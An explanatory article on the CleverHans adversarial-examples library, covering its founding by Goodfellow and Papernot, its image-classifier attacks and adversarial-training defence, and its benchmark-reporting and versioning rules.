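# CleverHans, the adversarial examples library by Nicolas Papernot and Ian Goodfellow

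## What is CleverHans, who built it, and what problem was it meant to solve?

CleverHans is an open-source Python library for attacking machine learning models with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, usually slightly, to make a model err. Ian Goodfellow, then a research scientist at OpenAI, and Nicolas Papernot, then a doctoral student at Pennsylvania State University, released it in September 2016. A researcher who claims that a model resists adversarial examples has to attack the model to prove it, and a badly written attack makes almost any model look resistant. Goodfellow and Papernot wanted researchers to run the same attack code so that results from different groups could be compared.

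### Adversarial examples and how researchers score them

The standard illustration of an adversarial example is a photograph of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, correctly labelled the photograph as a panda. Goodfellow and his colleagues then added a faint pattern of noise, calculated from the model itself, and GoogLeNet labelled the result a gibbon. The two pictures look the same to a human. The noise changed each colour value by 0.007 on the model's input scale, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

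According to Goodfellow and colleagues, such small changes can have a large effect because they add up over many pixels. Suppose a model multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight and adds up the products, and the weights have an average size of 0.1 (these numbers are invented). An attacker who knows the weights can change every pixel by 0.007 in whichever direction raises the total. Each change adds only 0.0007 on average, but together they add 7, which may be enough to change the model's answer. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Neural networks are more complicated than one weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like one for the same attack to work.

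Adversarial examples were known before 2014. In a Berkeley guest lecture, *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, Goodfellow (2016) dated the first work on fooling a spam filter to 2004 and the first attacks on neural networks to 2013. He coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write one of the 2013 papers. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) later recommended a broader definition that covers any input an attacker designed to cause a mistake. His examples included his own phone picture of an apple in a mesh bag, which a vision model could describe only as "material". Most research still uses small changes to existing images because the correct answer is already known. If the change is small enough, an altered panda is still a panda, so researchers can score the model's answer automatically instead of paying a person to look at the picture.

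Researchers therefore fix a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker may make. They must also choose a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. The L∞ norm measures only the largest change to any one feature, so a budget of 0.3 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 0.3. The L2 norm measures straight-line distance, so the attacker can concentrate the whole change in a few pixels.

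The choice of distance measure matters. Goodfellow compared images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. In L2, he found a 4 and a 9 that were only 2.83 apart, while a 4 with random noise added, still plainly a 4, was 4.8 from the original. An L2 budget large enough to allow that noise would also let an attacker turn a 4 into a real 9, and the model's correct answer of 9 would be counted as an error. In L∞, the noise measured 0.3 and the closest pair of different digits was 0.76 apart, so a budget can allow the noise without allowing one digit to become another.

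In this literature, an attack is an algorithm that takes a model and an input and searches for an adversarial example within the budget. A defence is a change to a model or its training meant to make attacks fail. To score a defence, researchers run an attack on each image in a test set and measure the share of images the model still labels correctly, called the robust accuracy.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested one type of neural network on MNIST images in which each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, had been changed by up to 0.25. The network mislabelled 89.4% of these adversarial examples. The researchers then tried adversarial training, which means training the model on adversarial examples with the correct labels. The error rate fell to 17.9%, so robust accuracy rose from 10.6% to 82.1%.

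That 82.1% is the model's accuracy against a single attack that is quick and takes little computation. A user would like to know how often the model stays right against *every* change within the budget. An attack tries only some of those changes, so the measured accuracy can never be lower than the true one and may be far higher. Goodfellow made this point about the field in general in 2018, calling accuracies under attack "usually upper bounds". OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), a blog post Goodfellow and Papernot co-wrote with others, had already warned that an attacker with more computing power could easily break adversarial training.

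### Why results needed shared code

The two founders built CleverHans on the argument that if robust accuracy depends on the attack, it also depends on how well someone programmed the attack. In *cleverhans v2.0.0*, the 2017 edition of a technical report that first appeared in October 2016, Papernot, Carlini and colleagues (2016) wrote that high accuracy under attack may come from a robust model, but "might also indicate the use of a weaker attack implementation". A reader cannot tell which explanation is right from the accuracy figure alone.

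Two hypothetical defences, A and B, show how a bug in attack code can make a comparison misleading even when everyone reports their results honestly. A's inventors write their own attack code, and a bug makes every change a third as large as the budget ε allows. They report a robust accuracy of 90%. B's inventors implement the same attack correctly and report 70%. Both papers name the same attack and the same ε, so A appears to be better by 20 points. But if the correct code reduces A's accuracy to 35%, B is the better defence.

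Papernot and colleagues' remedy was a reference implementation, a version of each attack that everyone would treat as the standard. Had both teams used it, the difference between A and B could not have come from the code. Sharing helps even when the shared code has a bug, since both scores then suffer from the same bug, and a single correction lets both teams run their tests again. (The bug might still flatter one defence more than the other, so the ranking isn't guaranteed.)

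Shared code was also useful for building defences. Adversarial training needs adversarial examples while the model is learning, so a programmer who wants to train a robust model also needs a working attack. If the attack code is faulty and the programmer also uses it to test the model, the error undermines both the training and the test.

However, Papernot and colleagues claimed more than this argument supports when they wrote that researchers who used the library could "be assured" that high accuracy on a benchmark meant a robust model. Shared code rules out bad programming as the reason for a high score, but a correctly programmed attack may still be the wrong one for the defence being tested.

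The founders knew this. Their 2017 post for OpenAI describes a hypothetical classifier that gives only its top answer, "airplane", and no probabilities. Most attacks change the image slightly and check whether the probability of "cat" rises. Without probabilities, such an attack fails and the classifier scores well, even though every image that fooled it before still does. An attacker can train a separate model that does give probabilities, find adversarial examples for that model, and try them on the original, where they very often work. This false security is called gradient masking, and Goodfellow, Papernot and their co-authors at OpenAI thought that even adversarial training produced some of it by accident. To expose it, a tester may need an adaptive attack, which is designed for the particular defence under test, and no library can include such attacks for defences that nobody has invented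 yet.

The case for the library included the claim that shared code makes results easier to compare, which is hard to dispute. It also included a weak claim, that shared code certifies a model as robust, which does not follow. The difference between these claims shaped much of the library's later history.

### From first release to OpenAI's recommendation

Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the code repository to 15 September 2016. The first public release listed in CleverHans' *Releases* came out on 19 September with one attack and a tutorial. Goodfellow, Papernot and Patrick McDaniel, the Penn State professor who supervised Papernot's doctorate, published the first technical report in October. Goodfellow ended his Berkeley lecture on 5 October with a slide about the library, which offered standard attacks "for adversarial training and reproducible benchmarks".

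CleverHans was a joint project between OpenAI and a security group at Penn State, and each founder brought an attack he had introduced. Goodfellow's was the fast gradient sign method, the quick attack used in the panda example, and Papernot's was the Jacobian-based saliency map approach, which changes a few carefully chosen features. OpenAI and Penn State held the copyright jointly, and the MIT licence let anyone use the code for free. Papernot had a Google fellowship, and the US Army Research Laboratory sponsored part of the research.

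In December 2016 the founders added a blog. In the first post, *Breaking things is easy*, Papernot and Goodfellow said they wanted a place to share news of the library and ideas not yet firm enough for a paper. They observed that most machine learning research had assumed there was no opponent. They wrote that researchers knew many ways to attack models but "very few ways of defending" them, and hoped for more effective defences by December 2017.

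In its post of 24 February 2017, OpenAI pointed readers to CleverHans if they wanted to try breaking their own models. Both of the library's founders were among the post's six authors, so this was hardly an independent endorsement, but it introduced the library to OpenAI's much larger audience. OpenAI also gave a reason for the work beyond computer security. It argued that adversarial examples were a concrete AI safety problem that researchers could tackle in the short term, because they showed simple models already behaving in ways their designers had not intended.

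### A horse that could not do arithmetic

The library is named after Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to add, subtract and multiply, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans had learned when to start and stop tapping by watching his questioners, who tended to bow slightly as they finished asking and straighten up when the taps reached the right number. Hans failed if he wore a blindfold or if nobody present knew the answer.

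Goodfellow and Papernot got the comparison from Bob Sturm, a lecturer at Queen Mary University of London who studied software that listens to music. The CleverHans documentation credits his talk "Clever Hans, Clever Algorithms: Are Your Machine Learnings Learning What You Think?" and a related paper. In *How music listening programs can be easily fooled*, for example, Sturm examined a system that sorted recordings into seven rhythms with 88% accuracy. Each rhythm in that collection tended to have its own tempo, and the system had learned the tempo. When Sturm slightly sped up or slowed down the test recordings, the system's accuracy fell to chance.

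Sturm called such systems "horses" and ran a workshop about them, which Nuit Blanche's *Sunday Morning Videos* (2016) covered. The workshop took place on 19 September 2016, the day of the library's first release, apparently by coincidence.

The founders used the horse to represent a model that does well on familiar test data without understanding the task. The comparison fits a weakly tested defence at least as well. Hans's audiences had good evidence that he gave right answers, but they lacked a test that could have shown he didn't understand the questions.

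### Contributors and custodians

CleverHans grew quickly beyond its founders, partly because they promised to add code contributors to the technical report's author list. The report had three authors in October 2016 and five that November, when Reuben Feinman of the security company Symantec and Ryan Sheatsley of Penn State joined for version 1.0.0. It had 14 authors for version 2.0.0 in 2017 and 26 for version 2.1.0 in 2018. In the conference tutorial *Tutorial on Adversarial Machine Learning with CleverHans*, Carlini and Papernot (2017) counted more than 40 contributors by November 2017.

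The work itself was much more concentrated. Ecosyste.ms counts 2,476 commits (saved sets of changes to the code) by 130 people over the project's life:

| Contributor | Commits | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Goodfellow | 718 | 29% |
| Nicolas Papernot | 526 | 21% |
| Nicholas Carlini | 195 | 8% |
| Fartash Faghri | 184 | 7% |
| All others | 853 | 34% |

The two founders made half of the commits, but commits vary a good deal in size, so these shares are only a rough guide to who did what. By the time of the 2017 report, all four of the top contributors by commits had a post or an internship at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. Goodfellow had moved there from OpenAI, Carlini from the University of California, Berkeley, and Faghri from the University of Toronto.

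The outside contributors came from institutions including Johns Hopkins, Tsinghua University, the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi and the Armenian research lab YerevaNN. One contributor, Jonas Rauber, a doctoral researcher in Germany, also wrote Foolbox, a rival library of attacks.

At least two of the main contributors went on to work in AI safety. Papernot co-directs the research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute at CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, according to his CleverHans Lab biography. Carlini moved from Google DeepMind to the AI company Anthropic in 2025. There he studies "what bad things you could do with, or do to, language models", according to *Nicholas Carlini*, a profile by the research mentoring programme MATS.

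Responsibility for CleverHans shifted between organizations as its founders' careers progressed. In 2016, Goodfellow, Papernot and Sheatsley were the official maintainers, and the code was under OpenAI's account on GitHub, the code-hosting site. By 2018 the same three still maintained it, but it had moved to the account of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software. The CleverHans documentation from that year lists Google as a third copyright holder.

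Papernot finished his doctorate and worked at Google Brain. According to a conference biography, Applied ML Days' *Nicolas Papernot*, he was due to start as an assistant professor at the University of Toronto in fall 2019. The research group he leads there and at the Vector Institute, a Toronto AI centre, is named after the library. The CleverHans Lab now works much more broadly on the security and privacy of machine learning, and one of its recent papers is about computer worms that use AI agents. The lab is also responsible for the library, and Jonas Guan is the point of contact.

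## How do the library's attacks and its defence work?

*Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016; this edition June 2018) described eleven attacks and one defence. Some attacks set a limit on the size of the change to an input and look for the most damaging change within it, while others look for the smallest change that fools the model.

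### The Model and Attack classes

Nearly every attack needs a model's outputs and its gradient, a list of numbers showing how fast an output rises or falls as each input feature increases. Researchers build models in different ways, so without a common format they would have to adapt every attack to every model.

CleverHans runs attacks through two Python classes, which are templates for objects in a program. A researcher first wraps a model in the Model class. This wrapper, defined in CleverHans' *model module*, gives access to the model's probabilities, its logits (the raw scores that it turns into probabilities) and its internal layers by name. An Attack object takes the wrapped model, and its generate() method takes inputs and returns adversarial examples. Once a model is wrapped, a researcher can switch attacks by changing a line or two, and anyone who writes a new attack can run it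 on any wrapped model.

With the wrapper, the attacks did not depend on a particular model-building package such as Keras, but they still required TensorFlow, the only option that the CleverHans source code for this version accepts. TensorFlow programs of the time first laid out a graph of calculations and then ran numbers through it. The generate() method adds the attack to that graph, so a programmer can build it into a larger calculation such as training. The generate_np() method takes ordinary arrays of numbers and returns finished adversarial examples.

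An untargeted attack is meant to make the model give any wrong answer, while a targeted one is meant to make it give a particular class that the user picks. According to CleverHans' *attacks module*, a user who supplies no labels gets an untargeted attack that pushes each input away from the class the model predicts. This avoids "label leaking", in which an attack that uses the true label leaves a trace of it in the altered image, and the model learns to classify the image from that trace. But if the model already mislabels an image, the default attack pushes the image away from the wrong class and may push it into the right one.

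### The fast gradient sign method, and a missing sign

Training lowers a model's loss J, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability, by adjusting the model's weights. The fast gradient sign method leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the input:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇J)

Here x is the original input, x* is the adversarial example and ∇J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function replaces each positive number in the gradient with +1 and each negative number with −1, and leaves zeros unchanged. Every feature with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss.

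In this invented example, a classifier multiplies three features by the weights (2, −1, 0.5), adds the products, and subtracts 0.6. A positive score means class 1 and a negative score means class 0. The input (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) belongs to class 1, and its score is 1.2 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.3, so the classifier gets it right.

If this is a logistic classifier, which converts the score into a probability, the gradient of the loss is about (−0.85, 0.43, −0.21), with signs (−1, +1, −1). With ε = 0.1, the attack changes the input to (0.5, 0.6, 0.3). The score falls by 0.35 to −0.05, so the classifier now predicts class 0.

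Without the sign function, the attacker adds 0.1 times the gradient itself and gets roughly (0.515, 0.543, 0.379). The score falls by only about 0.22, to 0.08, and the answer doesn't change. The fall is small partly because no feature moves by the full 0.1 allowed. Even if the attacker scales up the step until the largest change is exactly 0.1, the score only falls to about 0.04, because the other two features still move by less than 0.1. The raw gradient also shrinks as a logistic classifier becomes more confident. At a score of 5, the unsigned step would move no feature by more than about 0.0013, while the signed step would still move all of them by 0.1.

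The report by Papernot and colleagues gives the formula for the fast gradient sign method as x + ε · ∇J, omitting the sign function that appears in the original paper by Goodfellow and colleagues. The mistake seems to be confined to the report. Several other attacks in the v2.1.0 source code apply the sign function explicitly, and a later version of the *attacks module* describes a helper function that picks the best step for each norm. Under L∞, that step uses the sign of the gradient.

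However, anyone who programmed the attack from the printed formula would have built a different method. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) lists it separately as the Fast Gradient Value method, which sets no limit on the change to each pixel. In the example above, a tester using it would have counted the classifier as robust on an input where the correct attack succeeds. Goodfellow and Papernot had started the library to prevent this sort of error.

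For a logistic classifier, no change within the L∞ budget does more damage than the signed step. It moves the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, in this case 0.1 × 3.5. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this on a logistic model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With ε = 0.25, the attack raised that rate to 99%.

### Taking many small steps

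A neural network is only roughly linear. Its gradient changes as the input moves, so the best direction at the start of a large step may be a poor one by the end. The basic iterative method, which Alexey Kurakin and colleagues introduced, takes several smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient before each one:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ)))

If a feature differs from its original value by more than ε, the clip function reduces the difference to ε. By default, CleverHans takes ten steps of 0.05 with ε set to 0.3.

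Projected gradient descent, from Aleksander Madry and colleagues, uses the same loop but starts from a random point within the budget. This may help if the gradient is flat or misleading at the original image. The two methods are so similar that CleverHans later merged them into one class with a setting for the random start.

Papernot and colleagues described this attack as restarting from many points, but the v2.1.0 code makes only one random start per call. To try more, a user has to run the attack repeatedly and keep the worst result for each image. A good reason to do this is that the default 40 steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.4, while the two edges of the budget are 0.6 apart. For a pixel in the middle of the brightness range, about a third of random starts are too far from the opposite edge to reach it in one run.

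The code also takes signed steps when the user chooses the L2 norm, even though they are no longer the best choice. On the three-feature classifier with an L2 budget of 0.1, a signed step lowers the score by 0.20, while a step along the gradient lowers it by 0.23. The basic iterative method in the same release passes the chosen norm to each step, so it doesn't have this problem.

The momentum iterative method, from Yinpeng Dong and colleagues, keeps a running total of past gradients and takes the sign of that total:

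gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J(xₜ) / (average size of its entries)

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁))

The decay factor μ controls how quickly old gradients fade, and at the default of 1 they don't fade at all. Suppose the scaled gradient for one pixel is 1, −0.5, 1 and −0.5 over four steps. The basic iterative method moves the pixel up, down, up and down, so it ends where it began. The momentum method uses the running totals, which are 1, 0.5, 1.5 and 1, so it moves the pixel up all four times. Momentum works well if the reversals are noise, but less well if the gradient has really changed direction.

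### Looking for the smallest change

The attacks described so far test whether a change within a given budget can fool a model. Several others search for the smallest change that fools it. A researcher can still calculate robust accuracy from these attacks by counting the model as fooled only when the change found is within the budget.

The oldest attack in the library, from Christian Szegedy and colleagues, searches for the image closest to the original in L2 distance that the model assigns to a chosen class, keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. It is called L-BFGS after the general-purpose optimisation algorithm it uses. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that the computation it required had made adversarial training hard to study, and they proposed their own one-step method as a faster way to generate examples.

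DeepFool, by Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, looks for the shortest change that takes an input across the boundary between two classes. For a linear classifier, the boundary is flat, so the shortest route is a straight line at right angles to it. The distance is the score divided by the L2 length of the weights, which in the three-feature example is 0.3 / 2.29 = 0.131. The change is about (−0.114, 0.057, −0.029), plus a tiny overshoot to cross the boundary. Which attack is better depends on the norm. DeepFool's change has a smaller L2 length than the fast gradient sign method's change to the same input, which was 0.173, but it moves the first feature by 0.114, which would exceed an L∞ budget of 0.1.

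With a neural network, DeepFool treats the boundaries between classes as flat, moves the input to the nearest one, recalculates and repeats, up to 50 times by default. To save time, it considers only the model's ten highest-scoring classes. It gives a quick estimate of how far an input is from the nearest wrong answer, but it can't target a particular wrong answer.

Carlini and Wagner's attack is slower and usually more thorough. It minimises a sum of two terms:

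‖x* − x‖² + c · g(x*)

g(x*) = max(largest logit of any other class − logit of the target class, −κ)

The first term is the squared L2 distance from the original image. In the second term, g measures how far the model is from predicting the attacker's target class. With the confidence setting κ at its default of 0, g is 2 if the target has a logit of 3 and the leading class has 5. Once the two logits are equal, g is 0, and the attack can lower the sum of the two terms only by making the change to the image smaller. With a higher κ, g reaches 0 only when the target leads by that margin.

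The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to fooling the model relative to staying close to the original. In the three-feature example, g equals the score while the score is positive. With c = 0.05, the best compromise lowers the score only to about 0.17, so the attack fails. Once c reaches about 0.114, the attack reaches the boundary with a change of length 0.131, the same as DeepFool's. In their 2016 paper *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner reported that their attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and that it always succeeded with c above 1, but less efficiently. They therefore searched for a good value of c for each image, and CleverHans does the same.

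Pixels also have to stay between 0 and 1. The attack ensures this by replacing each pixel with ½(tanh(w) + 1), which is always in that range, and adjusting w freely, rather than by clipping. Carlini and Wagner adjusted w with Adam, a standard optimisation algorithm, according to *Torchattacks* (2020), the report on a later attack library, which also gives the formula. CleverHans uses Adam too, but the rival library Adversarial Robustness Toolbox used plain gradient descent with a search over step sizes, according to *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018). Results that two papers report for "the Carlini–Wagner attack" may therefore come from different optimisation algorithms.

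Carlini and Wagner designed three versions of their attack, each with a different way of measuring the change to the input. CleverHans includes only the L2 version, which *Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks* (2018) describes as the most powerful.

Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues' elastic-net method adds another penalty to Carlini and Wagner's sum, equal to β times the L1 norm, the total size of all the changes. With β = 0, the method is the same as the Carlini–Wagner attack. After each step, it shrinks every pixel's change by β and cancels any change smaller than β. With the default β of 0.001, a change of 0.5 becomes 0.499 and a change of 0.0004 disappears. The resulting adversarial examples leave more pixels unchanged. Papernot and colleagues cited experiments in which the method defeated adversarially trained models with little visible distortion.

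Papernot's saliency-map attack goes further in this direction and tries to change as few features as possible, however large each change is. For each feature, it calculates a, how fast the target class's output rises as the feature increases, and b, how fast the combined output of all the other classes rises. If a is negative or b is positive, the feature scores 0, because increasing it would lower the target's output or raise the combined output of the others. Otherwise the feature scores a × |b|. A feature with a = 0.4 and b = −0.3 scores 0.12, which is higher than the 0.10 scored by one with a = 0.2 and b = −0.5. A feature with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 scores 0 despite its large effect on the target.

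The simple version of the attack increases the feature with the highest score, then recalculates the scores and repeats until the model outputs the target class or the attack reaches its limit on changed features. The library's version picks features in pairs. By default it adds 1 to each, which is enough to turn a black pixel white, so the changes are often easy to see.

### Attacking without gradients, and attacking inside the network

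All the attacks above rely on the model's gradient, so gradient masking can make them all fail. SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), which Jonathan Uesato and colleagues applied to this problem, estimates the gradient from the model's outputs instead.

The attack nudges every feature up or down at random, all at once, then nudges them all the opposite way and compares the results. In the three-feature example, the score rises at a rate of 0.5 along the pattern (+1, +1, −1), so the estimated gradient is (0.5, 0.5, −0.5). The true gradient is the weights, (2, −1, 0.5), so a single estimate is poor, but the average over all possible patterns is exactly right. A real image has far too many patterns to try, so the attack averages a random sample and uses the result to take a step within an L∞ budget.

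SPSA is slow, and the v2.1.0 code handles only one image at a time. SPSA also needs the model's logits, so it would fail against the founders' "airplane" classifier, which doesn't output them. CleverHans later added an attack that needs only the model's final answer.

The feature adversaries attack, from Sara Sabour and colleagues, alters an image within an L∞ budget until its activations at a chosen layer of the network are close to those of a second image, the guide. Papernot and colleagues wrote in their report that the optimisation uses L-BFGS, as Sabour's did, but the library's code takes small signed steps like the basic iterative method. The code also includes a twelfth attack, the virtual adversarial method, which their report omits.

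The default settings differ enormously in how much searching they allow:

| Attack | What it looks for | Maximum steps by default |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | High loss within ε | 1 |
| Basic iterative | High loss within ε | 10 |
| Momentum iterative | High loss within ε | 10 |
| Projected gradient descent | High loss within ε, from a random start | 40 |
| Feature adversaries | A match to another image's internal response, within ε | 10 |
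| DeepFool | Smallest L2 change | 50 |
| L-BFGS | Smallest L2 change to a target class | 5 × 1,000 |
| Carlini–Wagner | Smallest L2 change | 5 × 1,000 |
| Elastic net | Small mix of L1 and L2 change | 9 × 1,000 |
| Saliency map | Fewest changed features | Depends on the input |
| SPSA | Misclassification within ε, without gradients | User must choose |

For the three attacks with a multiplication, the first number is how many values of c the attack tries. A step takes longer in some attacks than in others, so the table is only a rough guide to running time.

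### Adversarial training, the only defence

To train a robust model with CleverHans, a programmer passes the output of an attack to the library's training function. The function then replaces the usual loss with an average:

½ · J(x, y) + ½ · J(x*, y)

Here y is the correct label, x is the clean input and x* is the attacked input. In the three-feature example, the loss is 0.55 on x and 0.72 on x*, so training works to reduce their average, 0.64. Because the attack is part of TensorFlow's graph, each round of training can attack the current model instead of reusing old adversarial examples that the model has already learned to handle.

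Goodfellow and colleagues had used the same equal weighting in 2014. It was their first guess, and it worked well enough that they didn't explore others. To check whether random noise of the same size would also work, they trained a model on images with each pixel randomly moved up or down by ε. Its error rate under attack was still 86.2%, against 17.9% with adversarial training, so the benefit came from choosing the changes adversarially.

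The first CleverHans tutorial showed how to train a model on MNIST digits, attack it with the fast gradient sign method, and then train it adversarially. A programmer could substitute a stronger attack. Papernot and colleagues considered the iterative method with random starts the most effective choice on MNIST. A Carlini–Wagner attack, with up to 5,000 steps per image, would be much too slow for most training runs.

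CleverHans had only one defence partly because of the state of the field. Papernot and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet proposed a completely effective defence and that adversarial training was the most successful so far. Defences were also harder to package than attacks. An attack needs only a finished model, which the Model class can wrap, but the defences of the time changed how a model learned. They therefore had to go in the library's training code, and a researcher with a different training program would have to rewrite them. As a result, CleverHans was mainly an attack library, and researchers who wanted to test any other defence had to supply it themselves.

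## What did a CleverHans benchmark number mean, and how did new versions change it?

Robust accuracy measured with CleverHans depends on the attack, its settings and the library release used. The maintainers asked researchers to report all three. They also adopted an unusual version-numbering rule to warn readers when a new release might change the results.

### The reporting rules

The rules are in the CleverHans README, the introductory file included with the code. Researchers should use the latest numbered release of the library, unless they are comparing their results with an earlier paper's, in which case they should use the release that paper used. They should also name the attack and report every setting that affects how it behaves. The maintainers had written these rules by November 2016 and have barely changed them since.

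The README for v1.0.0 also includes a sample sentence, in which a method scores 71.3% on a test set altered by the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.3. The sentence is a template rather than a finding. It names no model or dataset, and the 71.3% still appears in the READMEs for v2.0.0 and v4.0.0, although the code had changed a great deal. The technical reports for v2.0.0 and v2.1.0 have much the same sentence with an accuracy of 97.9%.

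The maintainers did improve the template in one way, by specifying the norm for ε. The v1.0.0 template gave no norm, while the later version specifies "max-norm", another name for L∞. The norm matters because changing each of an MNIST image's 784 pixels by 0.3 makes an L2 change of 8.4, which is 28 times what an L2 budget of 0.3 would allow.

The attack's other settings also affect the number. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, attacked one MNIST model with two versions of projected gradient descent, both with an L∞ budget of 0.3. One took 40 steps of size 0.1 and the other took 1,000 steps of size 0.04, and the longer attack was stronger. If a paper reported only "projected gradient descent, ε = 0.3", readers couldn't tell which version it used.

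Early users could easily break the rule about numbered releases without noticing. According to Ecosyste.ms, CleverHans first appeared on PyPI, the standard index of Python packages, on 3 July 2018. Before that, users following the README copied the repository and pointed Python at the copy. Unless they selected a release, they got the developers' latest code.

Using the same release as an earlier paper makes results comparable, but it can overstate a new defence's robustness. Suppose a 2018 paper reports a robust accuracy of 60% with v2.1.0, and a researcher later tests a new defence with v3.0.0 and gets 55% (these numbers are invented). The two results aren't comparable, so the researcher switches to v2.1.0 and gets 65%. The new defence beats the old one by five points in a fair comparison, but the researcher knows 65% is too high because a newer attack reduced it to 55%. Running both defences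 against the newer code would be better, but that requires the older paper's model, which may not be public.

### When a bug fix counts as an interface change

CleverHans uses semantic versioning, a common system that gives each release a major, minor and patch number. In v2.1.0, these are 2, 1 and 0. Developers raise the major number when they change commands or settings in a way that could break other people's programs. They raise the minor number when they add features that leave those programs working, and the patch number when they fix bugs.

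The CleverHans developers added a rule that a bug fix counts as an interface change if it alters benchmark results. Under the ordinary system, such a fix would usually raise only the patch number, because everyone's programs would still run. But people who use a benchmark rely on its numbers as well as its commands. If a fix lowers a model's robust accuracy from 80% to 60%, no program breaks, but any paper that compares the new figure with an old one is misleading.

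The founders had not yet found a bug of this kind when they published the first technical report, *cleverhans v0.1* (2016), on 3 October. Seven weeks later they released v1.0.0, which fixed two. According to the CleverHans release notes, an error in the function that calculated the loss had made training and attacks less effective. An error in the function that scored models could raise their measured accuracy but not lower it. The effect of the loss error is harder to judge, since a weaker attack raises measured accuracy but poorer training may lower it.

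So the first version of the reference implementation was itself partly a "weak implementation", the problem the founders had warned about in their report's abstract. But the numbering rule worked as they intended. They raised the major version number and gave the two bugs as the reason.

The release history since then is less tidy:

| Release | Date | Main changes | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
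| First public release | 19 September 2016 | One attack and a tutorial | TensorFlow, with Keras |
| v1.0.0 | 23 November 2016 | Fixes for two bugs that affected results | TensorFlow, with Keras |
| v2.0.0 | 23 August 2017 | Model and Attack classes | TensorFlow; Keras optional, Theano deprecated |
| v2.1.0 | 18 June 2018 | New features, including SPSA | TensorFlow |
| v3.0.0 | 21 November 2018 | Interface changes and stronger attacks | TensorFlow 1.8 or later; some PyTorch |
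| v3.0.1 | 27 November 2018 | Fixes to SPSA and projected gradient descent | As v3.0.0 |
| v3.1.0 | 1 February 2021 | Bug fixes and reorganised code | Last for TensorFlow 1; trial code for the new frameworks |
| v4.0.0 | 24 July 2021 | TensorFlow 1 dropped | JAX, PyTorch and TensorFlow 2 |

The developers raised the major number for v2.0.0 because programs written for v1.0.0 would no longer run, and nothing in their notes suggests that results had changed. They raised it again for v3.0.0 because they had changed the interface and because many attacks had become stronger, and they warned against comparing results from 2.x with results from 3.x. A new major number therefore means that results may differ, and readers have to check the notes to find out whether they do.

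The v3.0.0 release notes don't list which attacks had become stronger or by how much, so there is no way to convert a 2.x score into a 3.x score. If researchers tested two equally good defences, one in mid-2018 and the other in 2019, the one tested first would probably have the better published score because it faced weaker attacks.

Version 3.0.1, released six days after v3.0.0, is the hardest release to reconcile with the rule. It fixed the threshold at which SPSA stops early and the ε argument of projected gradient descent. A mistake in either could change a benchmark result, and if it did, the release should have been v4.0.0 under the rule, not a patch. The developers didn't describe the bugs in enough detail to show whether results changed, and the ε bug might only have stopped some programs from running. Few researchers can have published results from a release that was current for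 less than a week, but anyone who installed v3.0.0 and never updated kept the bugs.

The version number also doesn't cover everything in the repository. For v1.0.0, the developers changed the MNIST model in the tutorial to make it faster and more accurate. They later warned users that tutorials weren't part of the interface and could change at any time. A researcher who used "the CleverHans tutorial model" as a baseline would need to specify the model as well as the version number.

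### Attack bundling

In November 2018, the month v3.0.0 was released, Goodfellow argued that most papers were combining the results of several attacks incorrectly. He added a tool to CleverHans to do it better.

Papers often printed what Goodfellow called a Many Attack Table, a list of attacks with the model's error rate under each. In his made-up example, a model has an error rate of 3% under one attack, 11% under another and 99% under a third. The defence has failed despite the two fairly good results, because an attacker will use the attack that works. Other papers added a column with the highest error rate, in this case 99%. Goodfellow called this a Worst Attack Table and considered it an improvement, but it can still make a model look much better than it is.

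Suppose a researcher runs ten attacks on 1,000 test images, and each attack fools the model on a different 100 images. The model's error rate is 10% under each attack, so a researcher who reports the result for the worst single attack will report a robust accuracy of 90%. But an attacker who tries all ten attacks on each image will fool the model on every image, so the true robust accuracy is zero.

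Attack bundling gives the right answer here because it keeps the most damaging result for each image before averaging over the images. If *n* attacks each fool a different one of *n* images, the model's error rate is 1/*n* under any single attack and 100% under the bundle. The gap approaches 100 percentage points as *n* grows.

Real attacks usually succeed on some of the same images. If one attack fools the model on 300 of 1,000 images and another on 250, with 200 images in common, the stronger attack alone has a 30% success rate and the bundle has 35%. In his own test on MNIST, Goodfellow combined the 40-step and 1,000-step attacks with random noise and found the bundle only slightly stronger than the 1,000-step attack alone. The small gain isn't surprising, since his two main attacks were versions of the same method. Adding several random starts for each attack made the bundle stronger.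 Repeated random starts are a form of bundling, with each start treated as a separate attack.

A bundled error rate is at least as high as that of the strongest attack in the bundle, but like any measured error rate, it may be lower than the true one. For example, ten attacks that all rely on the gradient may do no better together than one of them alone against a defence that masks gradients.

Bundling can also save computation, because the program can stop attacking an image once it has fooled the model and move on to the rest. A researcher can set other goals, such as finding the smallest change that works for each image, and then plot how the error rate rises with the perturbation budget. Bundling can also test a defence that gives no answer when the model is unsure, by searching for mistakes that the model makes with high confidence.

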